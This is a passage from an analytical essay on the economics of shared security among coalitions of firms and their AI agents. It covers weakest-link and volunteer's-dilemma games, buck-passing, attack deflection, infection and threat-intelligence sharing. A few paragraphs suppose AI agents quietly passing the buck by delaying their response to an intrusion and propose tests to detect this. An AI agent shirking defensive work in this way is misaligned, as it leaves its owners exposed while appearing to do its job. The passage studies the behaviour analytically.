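The weakest-link coalition does worst here, reaching at most 30% of its best level. Yet Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be least in weakest-link defences and greatest in best-shot ones. This result and their prediction can both be right, because the ranking depends on how alike the members are. If all three valued protection at 10/3 times ln *D*, each would be willing to contribute up to 10/3 in a weakest-link defence, which is the group's best level. In the other two kinds of defence, they would still stop at 10/3, far below the best level of 10.

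For the same reason, a fourth member that values protection at half of ln *D* would leave the total-effort coalition at 6 but lower the weakest-link one to 0.5. Varian gets a similar result when members value protection equally but have different costs. As a coalition grows, the lowest cost among its members is likely to fall, which makes a total-effort system more reliable. The highest cost is likely to rise, which makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

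### When members do not trust one another to contribute

Laboratory groups often fail at weakest-link defence, even though it should be easy for identical members, since none gains by doing less than the others. *When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), starts from the best-known experiment, published by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in 1990. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. Each step of effort cost a player 0.10, and each step up in the group's minimum earned everyone 0.20. Each player earned 1.30 if all chose 7 and 0.70 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while one other person chose 1 earned only 0.10.

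Effort quickly fell to the lowest level, and several other laboratories found the same with groups of 6 to 14. When the experimenters removed the penalty for exceeding the minimum, groups soon reached the top level. When they restored it, effort collapsed again. Pairs who stayed together coordinated on 7, but pairs whose partners changed each round did not.

When the rest of the group chose 7, no player in this game could gain by choosing less. Players chose low effort because they feared that someone else would. An observer who saw only the contributions could easily mistake this for free riding and might choose the wrong remedy. A firm that has stopped patching because it expects its neighbours to be careless needs evidence that they are not, and paying it to patch would waste money if they really are careless.

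Devetag and Ortmann list many changes that help groups coordinate, including smaller groups, more rounds and messages before play about what people intend to do. Groups also did better when they started small and added people slowly, provided that newcomers learned of the group's record. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. This is reasonable for groups that can talk, but less so for strangers who cannot. The timing of communication also matters. Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2023) found that free communication after each round of a weakest-link game raised effort only temporarily, whereas letting players pay to punish one another raised it substantially.

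Letting members act in turn can remove the fear. Varian shows that when the second member can see what the first has done, the only equilibrium in a weakest-link defence is the highest level of effort that both are willing to support, because the first knows the second will match it. This may be why Harrison and Hirshleifer, whose players moved in sequence, found behaviour close to the theory in all three kinds of defence.

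In a total-effort defence, protection can fall when members act in turn. If the largest of the three members moves first and can commit to supplying nothing, the middle one will supply 3 units, and protection falls from 6 to 3. The largest member's payoff is then 6 ln 3, or about 6.6, compared with about 4.8 if it supplies 6 units itself. Varian advises having the member with less to gain relative to its costs move first. For the five firms, this would mean that a shared display of who has patched is useful, but that a firm with a great deal to lose should not be able to announce early that its agent will not contribute to the joint monitoring.

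### The volunteer's dilemma

Some defensive tasks need doing only once. Suppose every agent on a network notices the same compromised machine and any one of them can disconnect it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of *n* members receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and nobody receives it otherwise. Any member who acts gives up *k*, which is smaller than *b*. The game is a best-shot defence in which each member can do only the whole job or none of it.

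There are *n* equilibria in which exactly one member acts. They work well, but the members need some way of choosing between them. If they cannot tell one another apart or communicate, the natural prediction is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each acts with the same probability *p*. Acting gives a member *b* − *k* for certain. Waiting gives it *b* unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. A member is willing to leave its choice to chance only if the two are equally good:

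*b* − *k* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹]

It follows that (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *k*/*b*. The chance that nobody at all acts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals (*k*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, the results are:

| Members | Chance that a given member acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

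So a larger coalition is more likely to leave the machine connected, even though it has more members who could disconnect it. This is because a member is indifferent between acting and waiting only when there is a 10% chance that all the *others* will fail to act, whatever the size of the group. The group fails if all the others fail to act and the member also waits, which it nearly always does in a large group. Members gain nothing on average from the chance to free ride, since each expects *b* − *k*, the same as it would get by acting every time.

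In one experiment, people in large groups volunteered far more often than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one person volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, close to the prediction, and 21% did in the group of 103, where the theory predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

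There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so their success rate alone proves little. But if a fifth of people volunteer, a group of 100 will almost certainly include a volunteer. The large groups did lose money, since about 22 people in the group of 103 paid when only one needed to. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) gave people 20 rounds to learn the game, in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the theory. They explain this by assuming that each person's choice is partly random, which makes a large group more likely to include someone who volunteers by chance.

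Motives other than money can also affect whether people volunteer. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 online workers were hired to rate comments for hate speech. The researchers then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate 30 more. If at least one person volunteered, everyone in the team earned a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% volunteered whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When the researchers told other workers that the extra ratings served no further purpose, team size did affect volunteering.

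*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) looked for people who prefer to be the one who helps. One member of each group missed out on a 10-dollar bonus, and the first to volunteer would give up 1 or 4 dollars to make up for it. Depending on the cost and on whether helpers were named publicly, 15% to 36% volunteered immediately, although somebody else might have paid if they had waited. Another 17% to 42% would not help even when nobody else could.

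These results are much less reassuring about AI agents than about people. Five copies of one agent with the same instructions and information can differ only by chance, as the symmetric equilibrium assumes. If they also calculate their owners' costs accurately, they lack both the errors and the wish to help that keep large human groups from failing. An agent trained to be helpful might instead behave like Hillenbrand and colleagues' workers, in which case all five copies would rush to disconnect the machine.

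Agents may also act too late, a danger that a one-shot game cannot capture. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one of them to volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in two-thirds of those cases the volunteer came forward only in the last moments. An intruder could do a lot of damage while each agent waits for another to act.

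### Different defences need different remedies

For a best-shot task, the coalition can appoint a responder in advance. This replaces the mixed equilibrium with one in which exactly one member acts, so there is no gap or duplicated work, and it requires only a rota. Varian's analysis suggests choosing the member that can do the job with the fewest resources, which may not be the member with the strongest reason to act. The coalition should also name a deputy in case the responder fails. If each fails one time in ten and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a hundred, but two copies of the same AI model may well miss the same intrusion.

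Appointing someone settles who does the work but not how much. If the largest of the three members is appointed, it will still stop at 6 units. The others have to pay part of the cost of each unit to get it to 10.

The total-effort coalition needs cost sharing for the same reason, since help given to a single member tends to reduce what members buy themselves. If a government gave the three members 2 free units of monitoring, the largest would buy 4 instead of 6 and the total would not change. If the members instead split the price of every unit in proportion to what each gains, as NATO roughly did for its pipelines, they would all want more monitoring.

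In a weakest-link defence, helping one member does work if it is the right one. Suppose the largest member offers to pay for the smallest member's protection as well as its own. Raising the common level *L* by a unit then costs the largest member 2 and is worth 6/*L* to it, so it will go up to 3, which is also the most the middle member will match. The highest stable level rises from 1 to 3, close to the best level of 10/3. The smallest member pays nothing, as in the total-effort case, but the largest is still about 1.6 better off than when everyone stayed at 1.

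The largest member may have a still better option, which is to protect only itself. Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link defence with an island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall, and everyone floods if the lowest stretch fails. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a worried resident can also build a wall between its own land and its neighbour's. In his example of a square island with two owners, this takes three side-lengths of wall instead of two, at one and a half times the cost. A firm can do much the same by isolating its own machines from the rest of a shared network.

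If defending itself alone meant paying one and a half times the usual price, the largest of the three members would buy 4 units for itself and end up about 1.7 better off than if it paid for the smallest member's defence. It would prefer isolation at any price below double the usual one. The group as a whole would do better if the largest member helped, so the others would need to contribute something to keep it from withdrawing. A weakest-link coalition therefore depends on isolation being expensive or on the weaker members having something to offer in return.

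How much help the weakest member needs also depends on the attacker. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the side with more to gain relative to its costs prevails. A defender that prevails does just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise, the defender has to work at its limit and the attack continues. So a little more help may make a large difference if it is enough to deter the attacker.

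Legal liability also has to fit the type of defence. In a total-effort system, Varian finds that the member with the lowest costs should pay for the others' losses whenever the system fails. Full compensation leaves the others no reason to make any effort, but the best plan does not need their effort. The same rule would fail in a weakest-link system, where one fully compensated member that does nothing leaves everybody unprotected. Varian instead proposes a standard of due care, under which a member has to pay only if its effort falls below a set level. For the five firms, that might mean a deadline for installing security updates. Sandler (2006) likewise concludes that the right policy for alliances and counter-terrorism can depend on how contributions combine.

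## How can one member push costs or attacks onto another?

A firm that stops watching a shared network leaves its neighbours to decide whether to do the extra work. It can also burden them more directly by waiting for a neighbour to fight an attacker that threatens them both, by looking so well protected that the attacker targets a neighbour instead, or by leaving its own machines open so that an infection spreads from them. Waiting and infection usually leave a coalition with too little protection, but diverting attackers to neighbours can make members spend too much on protection.

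### Waiting for someone else to fight

Political scientists call it buck-passing when a state leaves others to confront a rising threat. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes two motives. A state may want to avoid the burden, as any free rider does, or it may expect to come out stronger if the other powers exhaust one another. In the 1930s, some British and French leaders could hope that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to the finish. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead.

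Allies can also make the opposite mistake, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. A state whose security depends on an ally has to follow it into war, however reckless the ally is. In 1914, Germany would have stood alone in the middle of Europe if Austria-Hungary had collapsed, so it could not threaten to stay out of Austria-Hungary's war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world of several great powers is prone to both mistakes, but his theory could not predict which one to expect.

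According to Christensen and Snyder, whether a member leaves an ally to fight alone depends on whether its leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. Suppose a self-interested member would lose 30 by joining a neighbour's fight, which would save the neighbour, and 100 if the neighbour fell. If the neighbour has an 80% chance of holding out alone, the member loses only 20 on average by waiting, so it waits. If the chance is 40%, it would lose 60 on average by waiting, so it joins. Waiting is the better choice whenever the chance is above 70%. Before 1914, leaders thought attack was strong and feared that an ally would fall quickly, so they joined. Before 1939, they thought defence was strong and expected their allies to hold out, so they waited. Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders were wrong both times. A member that waits because it believes the neighbour's chance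 is 80%, when it is really 40%, avoids the loss of 30 but loses 60 on average.

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War. Snyder and Christensen reply in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they never tried to explain why the war began, only why it spread across the continent. This narrower claim answers part of the objection. Their account of the 1930s does not depend on who is right about 1914. But they chose their variables to explain two known cases, so the theory's fit with those cases is little evidence of how well it would predict a third.

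The reasoning about beliefs can still apply to AI agents, since an agent that overrates its neighbour's defences will wait too long to help. Chain-ganging is also possible. If one firm's agent strikes back at an intruder and provokes a larger attack, the other firms may have to defend that firm because a breach there would expose their own systems. Buck-passing among agents may also be harder to notice than American burden shifting in NATO, because Washington announces what it is doing, while an agent can pass the buck just by delaying. An agent also passes the buck, in a small way, when it reports a flaw in free software to the volunteer maintainers without offering a fix.

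### Sending the attacker next door

A burglar choosing among identical houses will avoid one with an alarm sign. Kunreuther and Heal point out in *Interdependent Security* (2002) that the sign increases the danger to the other houses. If the burglar picks one of *n* houses at random, each has a 1/*n* chance of being burgled. Once one owner puts up a sign, that chance rises to 1/(*n* − 1) for each of the others.

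Suppose an attacker will breach one of five firms and cause a loss of 100, so each firm expects to lose 20. One firm buys visible protection for 15, and the attacker now chooses among the other four, whose expected losses rise to 25 each. The protected firm is 5 better off, while the other four are 20 worse off in total. They now have even more reason to buy protection, and all of them do. If the attacker then picks at random among five equally protected firms, each firm has paid 15 and still expects to lose 20, so the group has spent 75 without reducing its total loss.

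This is the reverse of free riding, because these firms ignore the harm their protection does to others and so spend too much on it. It is still a social dilemma, and they would all be better off if they agreed not to buy the protection.

All the spending is wasted only if protection moves attacks without stopping any. If the attacker gives up once all five firms are protected, the firms have spent 75 to avoid a loss of 100. Even then, they can overspend if the price is higher. At a price of 22, no firm would buy first, because each expects to lose only 20. But if one firm buys anyway, the others' expected losses rise to 25 each, so they all buy too, and the group pays 110 to avoid a loss of 100.

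Hidden protection has the opposite effect, because an attacker who cannot tell which targets have it must treat them all as risky. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police switch on when the owner reports a theft. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the study, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with the device and about 60% of stolen cars overall. Each year, there was one fewer theft for every three devices in central cities. Theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after Lojack arrived. Other changes may have contributed to those declines, so the per-device estimate is more useful.

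Hidden protection suffers from ordinary free riding because most of the benefit goes to others. A Lojack, a tracking device hidden in a car, does not make its owner's car less likely to be stolen than the unprotected car parked beside it. The owner gains only from the better chance of recovery, which Ayres and Levitt put at less than 10% of the total benefit. In high-crime areas, the social benefit of one more device was up to 15 times its cost. Yet only 1.5% to 2% of cars had one, according to *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008).

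In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had the same device because Ford installed it in certain models in four states and its dealers advertised this. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records and found that theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thieves stole about 22 more cars a year of the same models in states without the programme, so roughly 18% of the averted thefts moved to other owners. The 2008 version of the study had concluded that most of them moved. Both versions found that some thefts moved, but their estimates differ enough to be a reason not to rely heavily on the 18%.

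Thefts did not clearly shift to other car models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular one. Similarly, an attacker looking for payment records may move to another firm that holds them rather than to the least protected neighbour.

A firm in a coalition therefore has more reason to buy visible protection, while the coalition gains more from hidden protection. The members could avoid this conflict by jointly paying for hidden sensors on a random selection of their machines and announcing only the number of sensors.

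Attackers can also switch methods instead of victims. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel that defenders can monitor and one that they cannot. In its numerical example, heavy monitoring raises the share of effort going into the unmonitored channel from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm done there from 0.15 to 0.40. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection encourages the worst attacks. But by the same formulas, harm through the monitored channel falls from 0.93 to almost nothing. Monitoring therefore makes matters worse overall only if a unit of harm through the unmonitored channel is at least 3.7 times as bad as one through the monitored channel. That is possible, since Nagaraj and Lee assume that the irreversible harm comes through the unmonitored channel, but a defender would need to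 estimate the ratio before cutting its monitoring. The result also assumes that the attacker never gives up.

### Infection from an unprotected partner

In December 1988, terrorists in Malta checked in a bag containing a bomb. Airline staff transferred the bag at Frankfurt and London without inspecting it, and the bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 follow-up, also called *Interdependent Security*, uses the case to show how one airline's lax checks can defeat another's careful ones. Their model covers any situation in which a member's risk depends on its partners' precautions as well as its own.

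Suppose two firms connect their systems, and a breach costs a firm 100. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach, which protection removes entirely. An unprotected partner also creates a 10% chance of infection, and a firm's own protection does nothing against that. A second breach does no further damage. If protection costs 19, a firm can expect these total costs:

| | Partner protects itself | Partner does not |
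|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | 19 | 29 |
| Firm does not | 20 | 28 |

If the partner protects itself, doing the same saves the firm the full 20 it would expect to lose from a direct breach. If the partner does not, protection is worth only 18, because one time in ten an infection from the partner would have ruined the firm anyway. So at any cost between 18 and 20 there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms protect themselves and one in which neither does. Both firms are better off in the first. If protection costs 19, for example, each firm pays 19 when both protect themselves, but expects to lose 28 when neither does.

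When protection costs less than 18, each firm buys it whatever the other does. Between 20 and 28, the firms face an ordinary social dilemma in which neither buys protection, although both would gain if both did. Between 18 and 20, each firm would buy protection if it knew the other would, so the obstacle is distrust, as in the weakest-link experiments. At a cost of 19, a fine of slightly more than 1 for being unprotected would rule out the equilibrium in which neither firm buys protection.

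The range from 18 to 20 is narrow because there are only two firms. Kunreuther and Heal note that on a computer network one compromised machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities, protection is worth 20 × 0.9ᵏ to a member when *k* others are unprotected.

| Members in the network | Value of protection if all others have it | Value if no others have it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 18 |
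| 5 | 20 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.1 |

In a large network, almost any price of protection allows a stable outcome in which nobody is protected. The problem is smaller for airlines because a bag can end up on only one plane. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline version, protection would still be worth about 18 however many partners were unprotected.

A coalition stuck in the bad outcome can escape it by persuading only some of its members. Suppose protection costs 15 in the network of ten. It is worth 16.2 to a member when two others are unprotected, so that member will buy it, but only 14.6 when three others are, so the member won't. If seven members commit to buying protection, the remaining three will buy it without any subsidy, and then nobody has a reason to stop. Heal and Kunreuther use the term "minimum critical coalition" for the smallest group whose commitment leads the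 rest to buy protection.

This changes if protection also blocks infections from partners, as it does for an airline that inspects transferred bags. In the two-firm example, such protection would be worth 28 to a firm whose partner is unprotected but only 20 if the partner is protected. At a cost of 24, one firm would buy it and the other would free ride. A coalition whose agents inspect everything their partners send should therefore worry less about distrust and more about members leaving the work to others.

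### Highly connected firms

In the examples so far, every member is equally connected. Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, drop that assumption in a model of financial firms that use AI agents. A compromise at one firm can spread to the firms it links to and onward along every path, weakening at each step. Each firm chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, and each extra bit of prevention costs more than the last.

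When a firm chooses how much prevention to do, it considers only the risk that starts with it and harms it, including any that spreads to others and comes back. The best level for the group also takes into account the harm to everyone else, so the gap between the two levels is proportional to the firm's total reach through the network. For example, suppose a hub can infect three firms that have no onward links, and each link passes on a tenth of the risk. The hub's prevention is worth 1.3 times as much to the group as to the hub, so the hub should do 30% more than it chooses to. The other three firms can't infect anyone, so they already do the right amount.

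In a simulated network of 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each, the gap is much larger because risk travels along many paths. The average firm should do roughly three and a half times as much prevention as it chooses to. Requiring every firm to do the amount that is best for the group reduces expected harm by 39.1%, not counting the cost of the extra prevention.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real firms. The model gives every firm the same potential loss and the same costs, and assumes that risk fades fast enough along the links for its total to stay finite. The underinvestment result also leaves out attackers who choose their targets, who might prefer the hub and so give it more reason to protect itself. The formula is therefore better evidence that connected firms tend to underinvest in protection than of how much more a regulator should require.

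Nagaraj and Lee also disagree with Kunreuther and Heal about the remedy. In their model, a firm's best level of prevention does not depend on what the others do, so there is no better equilibrium for a critical group to bring about. They conclude that only a mandatory minimum or cutting the links would close the gap. The two pairs disagree because Nagaraj and Lee add up the risks from every source, whereas Kunreuther and Heal assume that a firm can be ruined only once. If losses were additive in the two-firm example, protection would be worth 20 whether or not the partner had it, and there would no longer be two equilibria. Adding up the risks is a good approximation when breaches are rare, but when infection is likely and there are many partners, as in the table for networks, it leaves out the main reason members give up on protection.

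### Telling them apart among AI agents

All three ways of burdening another member can leave one firm with a breach that another could have prevented. An observer can tell them apart by strengthening one member's defences and seeing what happens to another member.

| When a neighbour strengthens its defences | Attacks that reach this member | This member's own effort |
|---|---|---|
| Buck-passing | Fall or stay the same | Falls |
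| Deflection | Rise | Rises |
| Infection | Fall | Rises or stays the same |

Both measurements are necessary because effort can rise under either deflection or infection, and attacks can fall under either infection or buck-passing. The last row also assumes that members cannot screen what their partners send. If they can, their effort may fall, as it does under buck-passing.

An experimenter could then run a more specific test for each mechanism. To test for buck-passing, the experimenter can tell an agent that no other agent is available to respond. An agent that acts promptly when alone but waits when others are available is passing the buck, while one that does nothing in either case is more likely to be incapable or badly trained. To test for deflection, the experimenter can give one member the same protection in every run but reveal it to the attacker in only half of them. Attacks on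 the neighbours should rise only when the attacker knows about the protection. To test for infection, the experimenter can cut the link between two members' systems and leave everything else unchanged.

A simulation can reveal these mechanisms only if its attacker can act in ways that produce them. A script that always attacks the same machine cannot reveal deflection, however the agents behave, and a simulation in which machines never infect one another cannot reveal underinvestment by a hub. The mechanisms can also occur together. If one firm's visible protection sends an attacker to its partner, the attacker may then reach the first firm through the link between them. Breach counts alone would make this look like simple infection, so the experimenter also needs a log of which machines the attacker tried first.

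## Why do firms keep threat intelligence to themselves?

When one of the five firms catches an intruder, it learns things the other four could use, such as the address the intruder connected from, the method it used and the flaw that let it in. Security specialists call this information threat intelligence. It is a club good because the firm can choose who receives it.

The simplest kind of threat intelligence is an indicator, a trace that others can use to recognise the same attacker, such as a malicious internet address or the sender of a fraudulent email. A description of the attacker's methods takes more work to write but stays useful for longer, because attackers can change an address more easily than their methods. A report of a flaw is the most sensitive kind, since it may show outsiders how to break into the firm that reports it.

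American firms exchange all three through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), each serving a particular industry. A presidential directive of May 1998 encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to create them (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003, *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*). Nineteen technology companies announced one for their own industry in January 2001 (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*). Companies reported few incidents to the early centres. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified a sharing centre.

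Since March 2016 the US government has also run a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Participants' computers send indicators to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which removes unrelated personal information and passes the indicators to the other participants in machine-readable form.

### When a partner's information replaces a firm's own spending

Gordon and colleagues model two firms that each protect one set of confidential data. Each firm spends *x* on security and shares a fraction *θ* of what it learns, so its partner receives the benefit of *θx* for nothing. A firm chooses its spending to minimise

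cost = *x* + *L* × *P*

where *L* is the loss from a breach and *P* is the probability of one, which falls with the firm's own spending and with what it receives.

In the simplest model, a unit of protection received from another firm is as good as a unit the firm spends itself. Suppose a breach would cost each of two firms 169 and its probability is 1/(1 + *z*), where *z* is what the firm spends plus what it receives. Without sharing, each firm would spend 12, leaving a 1 in 13 chance of a breach. If each shared half of what it learned and still spent 12, each would have 18 units of protection, more than it would choose to pay for. They therefore cut back until each spends 8 and receives 4, which makes 12 again. Each firm saves 4, but its chance of a breach is still 1 in 13.

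Both firms are now spending too little. If each raised its spending by 2, to 10, it would expect to lose about 2.4 less from breaches. But a firm that did this alone would expect to lose only 1.7 less, because part of the benefit goes to its partner.

So far the firms have had to share. If they can choose, each does better by keeping its information to itself. The table shows what a firm spends in each case, and its risk of a breach is the same in all of them.

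| | Partner shares half | Partner shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares half | 8 | 12 |
| Firm shares nothing | 6 | 12 |

In this model, sharing has no direct cost to the firm, but a partner that receives free information spends less and so has less to send back. If the firm stops sharing, the partner has to spend 12 instead of 8, and the firm receives 6 instead of 4. This result depends on the partner knowing how much it will receive before it sets its budget, as Gordon and colleagues assume. If the partner could not adjust its budget, the firm would have no reason to withhold anything.

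Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only Nash equilibrium is one in which neither firm shares, but their formulas allow others. A firm whose partner shares nothing spends 12 whether or not it shares, so it gains nothing by stopping. One firm can therefore keep sharing while the other only receives, although even a tiny cost of sharing would make the first firm stop.

Sharing can also make firms safer. Suppose a breach costs 100 and its probability is 1/[(1 + own spending) × (1 + information received)], so that the two kinds of protection multiply each other. A firm on its own would spend 9 and face a 10% risk. If two firms share three-quarters of what they learn, each spends 4, receives 3 and faces a 5% risk. In another of Gordon and colleagues' examples, the risk rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cuts its own spending by more than the information makes up for, but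 the firm is still better off overall. Joining an exchange can therefore be worthwhile even if firms then cut their security budgets.

### When sharing changes how firms compete

Gal-Or and Ghose model two firms that sell competing products. Each firm first decides how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then sets its price. Sharing can hurt a firm because word of its breaches may leak and put customers off. It can also help the rival, whose customers feel safer knowing it learns from others' experience.

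A firm can gain by helping its rival. Suppose each firm's sales in units equal 150 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Both charge 100 and sell 100 units. If one firm shares its information, demand for its own product falls by 5 units and demand for its rival's rises by 35. The rival can now charge 118. Some of the rival's customers then switch to the firm that shared, which sells 102 units at a price of 102. Its revenue rises by 4%, while the rival's rises by 39%.

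In this example, sharing is profitable only if the rival gains at least four times as much demand as the sharer loses. The required ratio is always above two, but it is lower when customers switch more readily between the two products, which is why Gal-Or and Ghose expect more sharing in more competitive industries. A ratio that high seems unlikely in most industries, since few people choose a bank or a hospital based on the threat intelligence it receives from competitors. It is more plausible for the members of the technology centre that Gal-Or and Ghose use as an example, which sell security products to large corporations.

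The two models make opposite predictions about spending. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm that receives more information invests more in security and shares more in return. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference mainly to customers' reactions. Gordon and colleagues leave these out by assuming that a breach at one firm does not affect the other's profits.

The models also differ on how shared information affects the value of further spending. Gordon and colleagues assume that it lowers this value or leaves it unchanged, as when a partner's list of malicious addresses saves a firm from compiling its own. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that it makes further investment cheaper. For instance, if a partner reports that one type of firewall keeps failing, a firm can avoid buying it and get more protection for the same money. Both kinds of information exist, so the same firm might free ride on address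 lists while spending more in response to reports about product flaws.

Gal-Or and Ghose get results closer to free riding when the cost of security grows with sales. Shared information then lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, and the rival uses the saving to undercut the firm that shared. In both models, firms left to themselves share less than would be best for everyone.

### Who contributes to the US exchange?

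AIS shows how large the gap between sharing and receiving threat intelligence can be. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) reported in *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) that only 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators with the agency through AIS in 2017, and only 9 of 252 in 2018. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) extends the record to 2024.

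| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators shared through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) depends almost entirely on one or two large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 when a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators left. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators open to all participants and 83% of those for federal agencies. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The totals count some indicators more than once because AIS sends the same indicator to several groups of recipients.

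The figures do not establish that 96% of participants in 2018 were free riding. Some participants represent many firms, such as the platform that joined in 2024, which passes on what its own customers contribute. Participants may also share by other routes, and many may have nothing new to offer. Reporting a malicious address is a best-shot task, since a second report of the same address adds little. A company that monitors thousands of networks will usually see an address first, so even the best plan for the group might have only a few contributors, though it would not leave the exchange so dependent on one of them.

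### Is free riding the reason?

Participation in AIS fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, even though the service is free to join and nobody has to contribute. Free riders would be expected to stay on those terms. The inspector general blames CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. But firms seldom need much persuading to keep something free and valuable, so many of those that left probably thought the feed was not worth the trouble.

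Participants' comments to the inspector general support this. Of the 17 interviewed for the 2020 report, 11 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do, and only 5 called the programme effective or helpful. Some had received false alarms. The ten private participants who gave their views for the 2025 report found AIS useful, but they were the only ones to respond out of 135 the inspector general approached, and satisfied participants may have been more likely to respond.

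Low quality could itself result from free riding. The inspector general considers the shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information, and others have little reason to join a feed with few contributors. But more data alone does not solve the problem. CISA officials said in the 2025 report that participants struggled most to pick out the indicators relevant to their own industry, and a security device with limited storage cannot hold ten million indicators.

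Contributing also takes work. In the 2020 report, three of the 14 participants interviewed about support had technical problems such as incompatible file formats, and three wanted training in how to use the indicators or send information back. CISA had no dedicated staff for AIS in 2017 and 2018, and by the end of that period the programme manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it. CISA stopped distributing classified indicators after 2023 because their successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff.

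A firm that withholds data because of the expense of preparing it may still be free riding, though the two are often treated as alternative explanations. Suppose a firm would have to spend 5 to prepare a report worth 2 to itself and 20 to others. If it doesn't prepare the report, it is free riding. If the report would be worth only 2 to the others as well, the firm is right not to write it. The inspector general's evidence of high costs and unhelpful data therefore shows why firms do not contribute, but not how much of this is free riding. To measure that, researchers would have to estimate what the withheld information was worth to others, which they could do by checking how many later victims an early report would have protected.

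Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because federal agencies hold back too, even though they don't compete for customers. CISA officials describe them as reluctant to share incident data automatically. Some agencies will share only with other agencies, some don't want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders, and some say they have nothing original to contribute.

Some organisations have stopped sharing because they distrusted the exchange itself. SC Media reports that the agency whose departure emptied AIS in 2022 left because of security concerns. Gal-Or and Ghose describe an earlier case involving CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting flaws. In January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, accused CERT of passing its reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and broke off relations. Firms had another reason to hesitate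 before reporting flaws that year, when someone intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

### The 2015 Act and its lapses

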